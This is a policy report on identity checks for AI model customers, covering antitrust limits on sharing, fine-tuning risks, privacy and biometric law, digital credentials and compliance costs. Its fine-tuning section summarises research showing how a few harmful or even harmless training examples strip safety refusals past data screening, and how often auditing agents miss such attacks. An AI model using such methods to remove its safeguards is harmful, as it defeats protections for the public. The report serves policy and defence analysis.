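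A company that receives a warning is usually still responsible for its own decision. If Anthropic closed an innocent customer's account because Amazon had sent a mistaken warning, the customer would complain to Anthropic, which might not be able to explain the evidence. The customer could also lose access to every other provider that received the warning. Shared warnings work best against operators who reuse cards, servers or software. They would be of little use against Marta, who has one account and has asked one question.

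### Trade secrets and competition law

Resellers guard their customer lists because a supplier that had the names could approach the customers itself. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition warned that forcing them to share the lists would cause "significant commercial harm". The concern is realistic, since Anthropic's partner agreement allows partners to give Anthropic a customer's contact details only if the customer has consented to direct contact, including for sales.

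Contracts could allow Anthropic to use such details only for safety checks. An outside auditor could also hold the list and report problems without revealing the other names. Tracing one request at a time discloses even less, which is probably why it has worked among competing carriers.

Competition law is another difficulty, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are rivals. American courts judge most cooperation between rivals under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. Sharing the addresses of a fraud network would probably be allowed. An agreement among all three to refuse a particular customer is riskier, because it could look like a boycott. Each company should therefore decide for itself how to respond to a warning.

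Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that AI companies were sharing little about distillation because they didn't know what the law allowed. The article agrees that narrow sharing would probably be legal, but expects cautious company lawyers to slow it down as long as each case needs its own analysis.

The US government has removed this kind of doubt before. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issued a statement that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyberattacks, and Congress wrote this protection into law the following year. *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* proposes the same two steps for AI. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill to protect legitimate work on AI security. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust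 Debate* (Miller) argues that existing law already leaves more room for coordination than many people think.

AI companies have also made a more controversial request, which has complicated the discussion. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they asked for a broad exemption that would let them slow down development together. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that subscribers sued four of the companies in September 2026 over an alleged agreement to do so. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) includes a debate about joint slowdowns.

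Exchanging details of fraudulent accounts is much easier to defend under antitrust law. It doesn't limit what any company develops or charges, and it harms honest customers only if the information is wrong. But lawyers for a company already defending an antitrust case may still advise it to wait for official guidance before sending a rival any information about its customers.

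## Why do fine-tuning services raise a separate problem?

The safeguards trained into a model can work even when the provider doesn't know who the user is. Claude, for example, should refuse to help a user make a toxin whether or not anyone has verified the user's identity. A fine-tuning service lets a customer train the model further, which can weaken these refusals for everyone who uses the resulting model. The provider therefore has more reason to know its fine-tuning customers than its ordinary account holders.

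### From a file of examples to a private model

Suppose a software firm wants a model that sorts insurance claims. It uploads a file of a few thousand old claims, each paired with the correct decision, to a fine-tuning service. It also chooses settings, such as how many times to train on the file. According to *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025), providers run classifiers on the file before training and reject it if the classifiers flag too much of the content.

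The service then trains the model to give the answers in the file. It can do this without changing the whole model. Tinker, a service from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, uses a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), adds a relatively small number of new parameters and trains only those. This takes a fraction of the computing power of full training, but the results are often somewhat worse.

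The fine-tuning service hosts the finished model, and the firm accesses it with an API key. *Surgery* (2026), a paper on defending such services, argues that the service provider is completely responsible for safety because it both trains and runs the model.

The Lyon firm builds the fine-tuned model into its product and sells it to 30 insurers, each with 100 claims handlers. The provider may have checked the firm once, before the fine-tuned model existed, but 3,000 people now use that model. It may also stay in use for years, while the firm finds new clients or a new owner. Ordinary apps have unidentified users too, but the safeguards that the model's developer trained into it are still in place. The Lyon firm's fine-tuning may have weakened or removed them.

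Someone else may also get hold of the API key. *Identity Lock* (2025) notes that these keys leak more easily than the models themselves, and proposes training a tuned model to respond only when the prompt contains a secret "wake word". A thief with only the key would get nothing useful. But the wake word can leak too, and it doesn't identify the person who types it.

### How little it takes

Researchers showed in 2023 that fine-tuning could undo a model's safety training. Training on ten harmful examples was enough to override many of the safeguards in both OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2. Doing this through OpenAI's service cost $0.20, according to Stanford's AI institute, HAI. The fine-tuned models also became more willing to help with many kinds of harmful request that the examples had not covered.

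Screening uploaded files makes such crude attempts harder but hasn't solved the problem. Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (*Jailbreak-Tuning*, 2025) used commercial tuning services to remove the safeguards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, even though OpenAI and Amazon Bedrock screened the training data (Google's Vertex AI did not).

Even entirely harmless training data can weaken a model's safeguards. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which such data greatly reduced how often two small models refused dangerous requests. It concludes that screening content is unlikely to catch this, and recommends that providers also monitor the training process. The test did not include the largest models, so the result may not apply to them.

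Honest customers can weaken a model's safeguards by accident. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tuned a model on text in Kashmiri, a language with little training data available. The tuned model sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not very helpful or coherent. A provider that finds weakened safeguards in the Lyon firm's model therefore can't conclude that the firm intended to remove them.

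### Testing the finished model

Because the training data may look harmless, a provider also needs to test the tuned model. A standard test sends the model a list of dangerous requests and counts how many it answers, but some tuned models behave well in such a test and misbehave only under conditions that the attacker knows.

Egler and colleagues used an AI agent to look for harmful fine-tuning. The agent could read the training file, question the model before and after tuning, and design tests based on what it found. It then gave the tuned model a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers tested the agent on eight models tuned with known attacks, all of which basic content screening had missed, and five tuned for harmless purposes. All 13 were made through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

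The table shows how often the agent caught the harmful models when the researchers set the alarm to go off in about 1% of audits of harmless models.

| What the agent could use | Audits that caught a harmful model |
|---|---|
| A standard set of 330 harmful requests | 19.4% |
| The training file | 23.1% |
| The file, questions to both models, and tests designed for the case | 47.7% |
| The same, plus summaries of the whole file and the ability to run code | 56.2% |

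The best version caught every attack at least some of the time, but it missed nearly half overall. The 1% false-alarm rate is also uncertain. It reflects a single false alarm in 100 audits, 20 for each of five harmless models, and five models can't represent everything customers legitimately train.

More tools did not always help. When the researchers allowed no false alarms, the version with every tool caught 6.2%, while the one without summaries and code caught 45.3%. Repeating the audit helped more. Under the same limit, an agent that could only read the file and question the models caught 5.6%. This rose to 49.4% when another agent reviewed ten separate audits and reached its own verdict.

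The auditing agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, and a current model would probably do better. But attackers can adapt too. They might fill the training file with material meant to mislead the agent, although the researchers' own attempts to distract it failed.

Other researchers are trying to make models harder to corrupt. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) groups these defences by when they apply. A developer can make the model more resistant before releasing it for tuning, and the service can give suspicious examples less weight during training or remove harmful parameters afterwards. *Safety Anchor* (2026), which proposes its own defence, reports that existing defences fail when an attacker keeps tuning.

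Since no defence is reliable, a developer should know what its model could do without any safeguards. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends testing dangerous capabilities on a version of the model that safety measures don't restrict. If that version could give serious help with a biological weapon, the developer has a strong reason to offer fine-tuning only to vetted customers, a form of tiered access. A customer who removes the refusals gains much less if the model can't give that help.

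### Who could check the customer?

The company that holds the customer's account and does the training is best placed to run KYC checks. That is sometimes the model's developer, but it can also be a cloud company or a service with no connection to the developer. The table summarises the main services' published conditions.

| Service | Models a customer can tune | Who may start a job | Who could run KYC |
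|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI's own | Existing tuning customers with recent use, until 6 January 2027 | OpenAI |
| Google Cloud | Gemini | Google Cloud customers | Google |
| Amazon Bedrock | Claude 3 Haiku, Meta's Llama models and Amazon's own | AWS customers | Amazon |
| Microsoft Azure | OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Customers who already tuned them | Microsoft |
| Tinker | Mainly open-weight models | Customers who accept its terms and trade-control conditions | Thinking Machines Lab |

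#### The developer's own platform

OpenAI is in the strongest position, because it can check the customer, read the training file, test the tuned model and monitor the prompts sent to it. But it is closing its self-serve tuning platform. OpenAI's *Deprecations* shows that organisations new to tuning have been unable to start jobs since 7 May 2026. Since 2 July, existing customers have been able to start new jobs only if they have used a tuned model within the past 60 days. From 6 January 2027, nobody will be able to start one.

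OpenAI told developers that its newest models reduce the need for tuning, according to Tessl, a software company that covered the change on its blog. Whatever the motive, closing the fine-tuning service keeps out unknown customers more effectively than a passport check would. But models that customers have already tuned keep running until OpenAI retires the underlying model, so OpenAI still has a reason to find out who uses them.

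Google develops Gemini and runs the cloud service where customers fine-tune it. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* explains how customers can start a fine-tuning job from the ordinary Google Cloud console or from their own software. Google could ask for more proof of identity when a customer starts a job, without depending on any other company.

#### A cloud marketplace

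Anthropic has relied on Amazon to offer fine-tuning of Claude. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) described Bedrock as the only fully managed service for tuning Claude. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024, is still the only Anthropic model listed in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*. Bedrock does not offer tuning for Claude Fable, so nobody can use it to strip that model's safeguards this way.

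Amazon holds the customer's account and runs the training, so it would have to do the know-your-customer checks. Anthropic could require these checks in its contract with Amazon, but it couldn't easily confirm the results because it has no access to the accounts where AWS runs Anthropic's models. Meta would be in the same position with Llama.

A marketplace may also keep offering fine-tuning after the developer has begun to withdraw it. In February 2026, Microsoft employee davevoutila announced that current customers could continue to train GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on Microsoft's platform (*Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*). Hundreds of customers had already sent trillions of tokens through their tuned versions. These customers can therefore keep tuning OpenAI's models even as OpenAI closes its own fine-tuning platform, and Microsoft decides which of them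 to check.

#### Open weights on somebody else's service

When a developer publishes a model's weights, any company can offer to fine-tune it. The developer may attach conditions, but it doesn't see the customer, the training file or the resulting model. Customers of Tinker, Thinking Machines Lab's fine-tuning service, accept the terms of whichever company made the model, and the lab's *Service Terms of Use* (revised in January 2026) states that the lab is not a party to those terms. The original developer therefore has an agreement with a customer it probably doesn't know about.

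Tinker's terms require more than an email address but less than know-your-customer (KYC) checks. Every user needs an account with accurate and complete details. Customers must not hide their identity, or buy or sell API keys without written consent. They must confirm that they are not on a sanctions or restricted-party list, and that no listed party owns 50% or more of them or otherwise controls them. The terms do not require a passport or company documents.

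A Singapore firm that Anthropic's ownership rule excludes could truthfully confirm all this if its Chinese parent wasn't on any list. Thinking Machines may monitor what customers do, but the terms don't require it to.

Thinking Machines also lets customers download certain open models after tuning them. Before the download, it can test the model and cut off access. Afterwards, the customer can run the model on any suitable computer, and no company in the chain will receive the prompts. To limit misuse through KYC, Thinking Machines would therefore have to check customers before they download the model. Even then, a customer it rejected could take the original open weights and tune them elsewhere.

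Thinking Machines Lab also publishes weights itself. Its *Model Acceptable Use Policy*, updated in July 2026, covers modified versions as well as the originals. That gives the company grounds to object if somebody misuses a tuned version, but it first has to learn of the misuse.

### When the EU treats the customer as a provider

A customer that changes a model enough can become a model provider under the EU's AI Act, with legal duties of its own. The Act does not define how much is enough, so the European Commission set a test in guidelines. According to the law firm Orrick's guide, *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

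In practice, the Commission assumes a modification is significant when it takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. A customer that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it uses a fixed threshold instead. Freshfields, another law firm, puts this at a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

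The Lyon firm would fall far below both thresholds. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so training a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens would take about 6 × 70 billion × 10 million = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations. The lower threshold is about 8,000 times as high, and the higher one about 800,000 times. The European Commission's *General FAQ* accordingly says that customers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

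A second guide, Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), explains that a company that did cross the threshold would have duties only for its own modification. It would have to document the training it added, for example, but not the original developer's work. The test applies only to companies other than the original developer, so OpenAI does not create a new model in this sense by tuning one of its own.

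Judging modifications by computing power is a sensible way to spare small firms paperwork, but it does a poor job of finding dangerous changes. Fine-tuning on the ten examples that weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards took very little computing power. Removing a model's safeguards might arguably change its systemic risk, but measuring computing power would not reveal that. Even a customer that did count as a provider would not have to identify the people who use its model.

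### What a name adds

An identity check can't detect a harmful tuning job. If a hospital and a criminal upload the same file, they get the same model, so the provider needs to run the same tests for both customers. Knowing who uploaded the file does help the provider decide what to do with an uncertain test result.

Suppose a service runs 10,000 tuning jobs a year and 20 are malicious (an invented figure). If the best audit agent performed as it did in the study, it would catch about 11 of the 20 and wrongly flag about 100 of the others. Only about one flagged job in ten would be malicious. If the service rejected all 111, it would lose many honest customers. If it knew who its customers were, its staff could call the Lyon firm, ask what the model was for and suggest changes to the training data. But the nine or so malicious jobs that the audit missed would still go through, even if the service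 had verified every customer's identity.

Knowing a customer's identity is most useful for attribution, or finding out afterwards who was responsible. Fine-tuning can leave better evidence than an ordinary chat because the service can link an account to a training file and the resulting model. Ansari describes a suitable control in which the platform verifies each customer, keeps request logs it can link to that customer, and gives regulators or auditors access under documented procedures.

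However, the training file may be gone by the time a complaint arrives, because Thinking Machines keeps customers' data only as long as it needs to run the service and comply with the law. And if one of the 3,000 claims handlers misuses the Lyon firm's model, the provider's records identify only the firm.

A verified name also deters some people. When an attack costs 20 cents and the account is disposable, a ban is hardly a punishment. An established company that has registered in its own name risks losing a service it depends on and perhaps being sued. Verification does little to deter an attacker who pays someone else to register, particularly if the attacker can download the tuned model before anyone tests it.

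## What do the checks cost in privacy and fair access?

Users who verify an account usually hand over a copy of an identity document and a face scan, and can no longer use the model anonymously. Others lose access altogether because they have no acceptable document or because the provider closes their account after seeing the document they submitted.

### What a check collects

Anthropic added a section on "verification data" to its consumer privacy policy in July 2026. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* quotes it. The data include an image of the identity document and the details on it, a photo or video of the user's face, the result of the check, and "facial geometry templates". A template is a set of facial measurements that software takes from one picture to compare it with another.

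Persona, the company that runs Anthropic's checks, may collect more. Its *Processor Privacy Policy*, which covers all its clients, lists the user's approximate location, the type of phone, and whether the user copied and pasted any details. Persona may also compare those details with records from credit bureaus, utility companies and mobile networks. Few checks will use everything on the list, and Anthropic says it asks only for the minimum it needs.

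The images stay with Persona, which may process face scans on cloud services run by Amazon, Google or the database company MongoDB. Amazon and Google, which both sell Claude, may therefore also host face scans of its users, though Persona encrypts any scans it stores.

Anthropic says it uses the data to confirm who users are and to meet its legal and safety obligations, and doesn't train models on the data. In June 2026, Anthropic also allowed Persona to use the data to improve Persona's fraud prevention. The later wording limits this use to providing and supporting verification and fraud prevention, but it refers to unnamed "fraud prevention partners", while the June version named only Persona.

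How long Persona keeps the data depends mostly on its client. For identity checks, Persona follows the client's instructions to destroy face scans either when the check is complete or within three years of the person's last contact with Persona. Cash App's *Biometric Privacy Policy* gives 14 days for the data Persona holds. OpenAI promises in *Age prediction in ChatGPT* that Persona will delete documents and selfies within seven days of an age check.

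| Check | Who holds the images | Time until deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, identity | Persona | Anthropic sets a limit but has not published it |
| OpenAI, identity | Not stated in its instructions | Not stated in its instructions |
| OpenAI, age | Persona | Up to 7 days |
| Other clients' age checks by Persona | Persona | Immediate, unless the client asks for longer |
| Cash App, face scans | Persona | 14 days at Persona; Cash App has its own rules for the data it keeps |

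An Anthropic spokesperson did not say when Persona deletes the documents, according to the Miami Herald, which cites TechCrunch.

### Conversations with a legal name attached

Passports reveal little about people's lives, and many hotels keep copies of them. Conversations with an AI model reveal much more, but a reader may not know who wrote them. A nurse might have asked Claude about HIV medication, how to leave her husband and how to report her hospital to a regulator. Anyone who obtained both those chats and her passport could blackmail her or tell the hospital who had reported it.

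Leaving out the name gives only partial protection. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with numbers in place of their names. Reporters at the New York Times identified user 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, from the searches alone. An identity check links a user's name to their chats directly, so it also exposes people whose chats contain no such clues.

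Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) introduced five-year storage for the chats of consumers who let the company train on them. The update doesn't apply to API use, including through Bedrock and Google Cloud. PPC Land reports that Anthropic separates flagged conversations from the user ID but can reconnect them to enforce its rules. If the user has shown a passport, reconnecting them can reveal a legal name as well as an email address.

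Courts and police can also demand these records. In February 2026 the US Justice Department argued that attorney-client privilege doesn't protect conversations with Claude, according to PPC Land. Once a provider has verified its customers' names, an investigator could ask for a particular person's chats or for the name of whoever wrote a suspicious prompt. Supporters of KYC want investigators to be able to identify someone who wrote a prompt about a nerve agent, but a government could use the same records to find out who drafted an anonymous leaflet.

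Extending the checks to intermediaries would multiply the copies of identity documents. If Anthropic relied on app developers to check their own users, someone who uses five apps might give a passport image to five developers. Suppose each holder has a 2% chance (an invented figure) of a breach in any year, independently of the others. If one holder deletes the image after a week, the risk is about 0.04%. If it keeps the image for three years, the risk is about 6%. If five holders each keep it for three years, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.98¹⁵, or about 26%.

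### Breaches so far

In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that an intruder had broken into a customer-service contractor's systems and may have seen about 70,000 users' identity documents. The contractor had the documents because users had submitted them to appeal decisions about their age. An appeals process can therefore create copies outside the main verification system.

Three months earlier, the dating-safety app Tea had exposed about 13,000 selfies and identity documents that women had submitted to verify their accounts. The app's privacy policy had promised to delete selfies after verification, but these remained in an old storage system. A promise to delete data quickly gives users little protection unless someone confirms the deletion.

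Verification companies also make security mistakes. In June 2024 the news site 404 Media reported that login details for AU10TIX, whose clients included TikTok and Uber, had been online for more than a year. The login details gave access to a system with links to people's identity documents. AU10TIX said it had seen no evidence that anyone had exploited the data.

Persona had a less serious incident in February 2026. Gioino (2026) reported that researchers had found nearly 2,500 accessible files. The files showed that Persona compared faces with watchlists and screened for politically exposed persons (people in prominent public positions and those close to them). Persona (2026) replied that the files were website code and contained no customer data. They were on a test site that an engineer had created on 4 February. Persona shut the site down on 16 February, 24 minutes after its security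 team learned of the problem. The published accounts don't show that anyone's passport leaked.

A leaked face scan does lasting harm, because a person can change a password but not a face.

### What the law limits

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a company collect only the personal data its purpose requires and keep that data only as long as the purpose lasts. It generally forbids using biometric data to identify people, with exceptions such as explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

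Financial companies can use the public-interest exception. The cryptocurrency exchange Kraken, for example, relies in its *Biometrics Policy* on its legal duties to know its customers and prevent money laundering. A model provider has no general KYC duty, so it will usually need explicit consent for the face scan.

That consent may not be valid. Under the GDPR, people must be able to refuse without suffering for it. Tanya Chib, a lawyer quoted by PPC Land, pointed out that Anthropic's policy presents verification as a choice but doesn't say what happens to users who decline. If they lose their accounts, many regulators would doubt that the consent was free. Anthropic could reduce the problem by offering a check without a face scan, such as a video call in which an employee looks at the document and the user's face.

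The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects. People can then usually ask for a human to review the decision and for meaningful information about how the software reached it. OpenAI's staff cannot override a verification result, and the company won't give further details about a particular decision, though some users can appeal. Whether this breaks the rule depends partly on what the user loses. The case is weak for a hobbyist who can't try a new model and stronger for a developer whose business needs it.

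The United States has no general federal law on biometric data. The best-known state law, in Illinois, requires companies to give written notice and get written consent before they scan a face. They must destroy the data once its purpose is met or within three years of the person's last contact with them, whichever comes first. The verification vendor Authenticating.com sets a shorter limit in its *Biometric Information Retention and Destruction Policy*, destroying face measurements within 24 hours of a one-time check.

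Illinois residents can sue for $1,000 to $5,000 per violation of the state's biometric privacy law, and Facebook settled one such case for $650 million in 2021, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. The law exempts banks that follow federal financial-privacy rules, but this would not normally cover an AI company. An app developer that ran its own face checks would face the same liability, so small intermediaries have good reason to leave the checks to another company.

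Persona's terms commit American users to suing individually instead of joining a class action. The terms also cover disputes with Persona's clients if Persona could be liable, so Anthropic might benefit too. A court might refuse to enforce this waiver if users barely noticed it. If the court does enforce it, few people are likely to sue over $1,000, although Illinois lets them recover their legal fees if they win.

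### People without the right document

The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity, though many of them also lack internet access and so are not potential customers. The checks can also exclude people whose documents have expired. Belarus stopped renewing passports at its embassies in 2023, so an exile in Vilnius may have only an expired passport, which both Anthropic and OpenAI refuse. OpenAI might accept a Lithuanian residence permit instead.

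People with valid documents can also get stuck in the process. EconoTimes reports that some Claude users couldn't change the document type they had selected when Anthropic asked for a second proof of identity. Others followed links to support pages that kept redirecting them.

### Bans after Russian and Chinese passports

In October 2026, Meduza collected complaints from Russian citizens in Georgia and Armenia as well as from the subscriber in New Zealand. Anthropic had charged that subscriber for another payment period two days before closing the account. Another user could export old chats but not send new prompts, and lost an appeal.

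One user with a Chinese passport told EconoTimes that Anthropic had approved their account on 31 October, then reviewed it again on 12 November and closed it. Other Chinese passport holders kept their accounts, so Anthropic was probably not rejecting every Chinese passport automatically.

Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) found no independently verified evidence that nationality alone had caused the bans. It also noted that nobody had authenticated the letter in which Anthropic cited a "large number of signals" to the user in Georgia. Those signals might include an earlier login from Moscow, which the user would have little reason to mention on Reddit.

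Anthropic has confirmed that it uses Persona to run the checks and that it sometimes bans accounts afterwards. Its spokesperson Michael Aciman said in June that the checks applied to a small subset of users with flagged accounts and gave them a way to appeal, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). Anthropic had not commented on the passport complaints by the end of October.

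In June, just after the US government barred foreigners from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Techzine suggested a different motive for Anthropic's identity checks. Checking passports might have let the company offer those models to Americans again. Shihipar, an Anthropic employee quoted by The Next Web, said the checks had nothing to do with the release of either model.

Meduza reported that the ban also hit Russians abroad who had no foreign residence permit, which suggests that Anthropic lacked proof of where they lived. If so, Anthropic could have asked for a lease or a visa. But the New Zealand subscriber's visa might not have helped, because New Zealand usually issues visas electronically and Anthropic's identity check doesn't accept digital documents.

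If the passport alone caused the ban, Anthropic might also have a legal problem. New Zealand's Human Rights Act forbids businesses from refusing a service because of someone's nationality or citizenship, with some exceptions. Britain's Equality Act has a similar rule. A provider can avoid this by asking for evidence of residence instead.

### Reasons to stay anonymous

A Russian journalist in exile might use Claude to search leaked documents for officials' names. Records of the journalist's passport, face and chats would be useful to the people in those documents. David Kaye, then the United Nations' expert on freedom of expression, argued in 2015 that anonymity deserves strong protection because it lets people form and share opinions without fear. Asking an AI model about a forbidden subject is arguably a way of forming an opinion.

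In 2007, South Korea began requiring large websites to check users' identities. In 2011, hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld. The country's Constitutional Court struck down the requirement in 2012, partly because it restricted speech without clearly reducing illegal posts. Identity checks for private AI chats would create a similar store of data, though they might discourage different behavior than the Korean rule, which covered public comments.

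Model providers can reply that nobody has a right to use a particular company's product, and that their existing checks cover only some accounts. The exiled journalist can still use an app that asks only for an email address. That option would disappear if providers made every intermediary verify its users. Some of those users would then turn to an unauthorised relay, whose unknown operator could read their prompts.

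### Delete sooner, or let somebody else check

The simplest remedy is to delete the images once the check is over and keep only the result, such as "passed on 12 November". This greatly reduces what a hacker can steal, but makes appeals harder, because staff can no longer look at the document a user says the software misread. A provider that wants one account per person also has to keep some data on each person it has verified. It could keep a scrambled version of the passport number, but then it wouldn't recognise someone who used a driving licence the second time.

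Another remedy is to have a separate body check the document and tell the provider only what it needs to know. OpenAI's age check comes close, since OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate but never the document or selfie. Users may also cover the document's identification numbers before they upload it. Anthropic's arrangement gives less separation, because Anthropic staff can open the records on Persona's platform.

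Splitting records between two companies protects users if one is breached, but a court can order both to hand over what they hold. A vendor with many clients is also an attractive target for attackers. Persona has served OpenAI, Anthropic and the games platform Roblox, among others, so one breach could expose users of all of them.

### Proving one fact without a name

A digital credential can prove a single fact about its holder. For example, a Russian citizen who lives in Lisbon could use one to show Anthropic that she lives in Portugal, a supported country.

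1. A Portuguese authority checks Darya's residence record. Her phone creates two linked keys, keeps the private one in its security chip and gives the authority the public one.
2. The authority lists facts about her, such as her name, date of birth and country of residence. It adds a different long random number to each fact, hashes the result, and signs the list of hashes together with her public key.
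3. Anthropic asks for her country of residence and sends her phone a new random number, called a challenge.
4. Darya approves the request. The phone sends the word "Portugal", the random number that belongs to that fact, her public key and the signed list of hashes. It also signs the challenge with her private key.
5. Anthropic hashes "Portugal" with its random number and finds the result on the list. It then checks the authority's signature on the list and the phone's signature on the challenge.

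Anthropic now has good evidence that the phone belongs to a resident of Portugal, but it hasn't learned Darya's name. The random numbers keep the other facts secret. Without them, Anthropic could hash all of the about 36,500 dates in the past century and see which hash appeared on the list. The challenge prevents a thief from reusing a recording of Darya's answer.

The authority's signature and the public key are the same each time, so two companies could compare records and discover that they share a customer. The authority can prevent this by issuing a batch of credentials that the phone uses once each. Alternatively, the phone can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it holds a valid credential without revealing the signature or the public key. Neither method helps if Darya pays with a bank card in her name.

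### What the EU wallet offers

EU law requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet, free for individuals, by the end of December 2026. The wallet is a phone app that holds credentials like Darya's, and its use is voluntary. Companies must register and declare which data they intend to request. Under the technical rules, holders can reveal one fact at a time through signed hashes. The law encourages zero-knowledge proofs but does not require them.

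The basic identity record in the wallet suits Anthropic's rule poorly, because the rule depends on where a customer lives, not on nationality. The record must include the holder's name, date and place of birth, and nationality, but the country of residence is optional. Some wallets may therefore let Darya prove that she is Russian but not that she lives in Portugal. A member state could fix this by including the optional field or issuing a separate credential.

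Anthropic and OpenAI would also have to change their rules, which currently require physical documents. The wallet would not help the subscriber in New Zealand or anyone else without ties to an EU country.

A wallet that withholds names also conflicts with some aims of KYC, because a provider can't check an unnamed user against a sanctions list or tell the police who asked about a toxin. A separate body could keep the names and reveal them only under a court order, but it would have to protect a register that both governments and hackers would want.

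### A credential can be lent or sold

The security chip makes Darya's private key hard to copy, but she can still approve a request for somebody else. A buyer in Shenzhen could start opening a Claude account and send her the code shown on the screen. If she scans it in Lisbon and confirms with her fingerprint, the buyer gets an account that Anthropic believes belongs to a resident of Portugal. Requiring a new proof every week would make this more tedious, but a paid straw account holder might not mind.

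Anonymity can make approvals easier to sell. If every proof looks different and contains no name, Darya could sell a thousand approvals without Anthropic noticing that they came from one person. A better design would have her phone calculate a code from the provider's name and a secret fixed in her credential. She would then have one permanent code at Anthropic and a different one at OpenAI. Each company could limit her to one account and recognise her after a ban, but they couldn't match their records by comparing codes. The EU wallet supports pseudonyms, but its rules don't clearly limit a user to one pseudonym per company.

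## Do the benefits justify the practical costs?

An identity check on one person costs less than $2. Most of the expense comes from staff time, setting up the system, and losing customers who give up before they finish. The checks might justify those costs if they kept out the people they are meant to stop, but a determined user can rent someone else's identity, steal a verified account or use a model that needs no account.

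### What a check costs

The payments company Stripe charges $1.50 to examine an identity document and compare it with a selfie, and the first 50 checks are free, according to Stripe's *The easiest way to verify identities*. The vendor iDenfy charges $1.35 per check with a minimum of $135 a month, or $0.90 for clients who commit to at least 6,000 checks a year. The entry plan from Persona, which runs Anthropic's checks, costs $250 a month, according to Capterra's *Persona Pricing*. Persona also offers eligible start-ups and small firms a monthly allotment of free services for a year, according to its *Plans to meet any business challenge*.

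These prices cover checks on individuals. Capterra lists Persona's checks on companies under a more expensive plan, which Persona prices separately for each client. A reseller whose customers are mostly businesses would need both kinds of check.

The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal for cloud companies gives the most detailed official estimates of the other costs (Federal Register, 2024). The proposal probably doesn't cover model access, but a reseller of Claude would have to do similar work. The estimate of $39 per check is for 20 minutes of an operations manager's time at $118 an hour, which is the average wage doubled to allow for benefits and overheads. Writing the identification programme would take the manager 80 hours and cost $9,440. Each year the company would also have to update the programme, for at least $4,872, and certify it to the government, for at least $1,729.

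The figures below are for a hypothetical reseller that must check all 5,000 of its customers in one year. The first column of figures uses Commerce's assumptions. The second assumes that the reseller buys checks from Stripe and that its staff review only one customer in ten (an invented share), those whose checks raise questions.

| First-year cost | Staff check everyone | Software checks everyone, staff review 10% |
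|---|---|---|
| Document and selfie checks | None | $7,425 |
| Staff time, at $39 per account | $195,000 | $19,500 |
| Writing the programme | $9,440 | $9,440 |
| One update | $4,872 | $4,872 |
| Annual certification | $1,729 | $1,729 |
| Total | $211,041 | $42,966 |
| Per customer | $42.21 | $8.59 |

The last three items cost $16,041 in total, however many customers the reseller has. That is about $3 per customer for a reseller with 5,000 customers, but $321 for a start-up with 50. Commerce's draft would ease this burden by letting a reseller adopt its supplier's programme. According to the proposal's text in the Federal Register (2024), Commerce also considered exempting small firms altogether, but decided against it because attackers could then get in through them. The same reasoning applies to model access, since barred companies would know to buy from small resellers if those were exempt.

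The costs could be much higher than Commerce expected. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition put the set-up cost for a small company at more than $1 million. For the reseller with 5,000 customers, that would add more than $200 per customer, or more than $40 a year if spread over five years. In the coalition's survey of banks, 97% had between 500 and 3,000 people working on KYC, while most carried out between 2,000 and 4,000 reviews a month. Even a bank with 500 people and 4,000 reviews, the most productive combination of those figures, would complete only eight reviews per person per month. But few resellers would need bank-style reviews for firms that spend $80 a month.

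Commerce estimated the total cost to American companies at between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year, but it lacked the data to estimate the benefits. The 2024 ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, an American company that processes medical payments, cost its owner about $3 billion. At Commerce's highest estimate, the checks would pay for themselves if they prevented one attack that costly about every 17 years. However, an identity check on people who rent servers would not have stopped the Change Healthcare attackers, because they got in with stolen login details.

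### Customers who leave and software that waits

Lost sales may cost the reseller more than the checks do. If 5% of the 5,000 customers left rather than show a passport, and each had earned the reseller $300 a year after costs (both figures are invented), the reseller would lose $75,000 a year, more than the whole automated programme costs.

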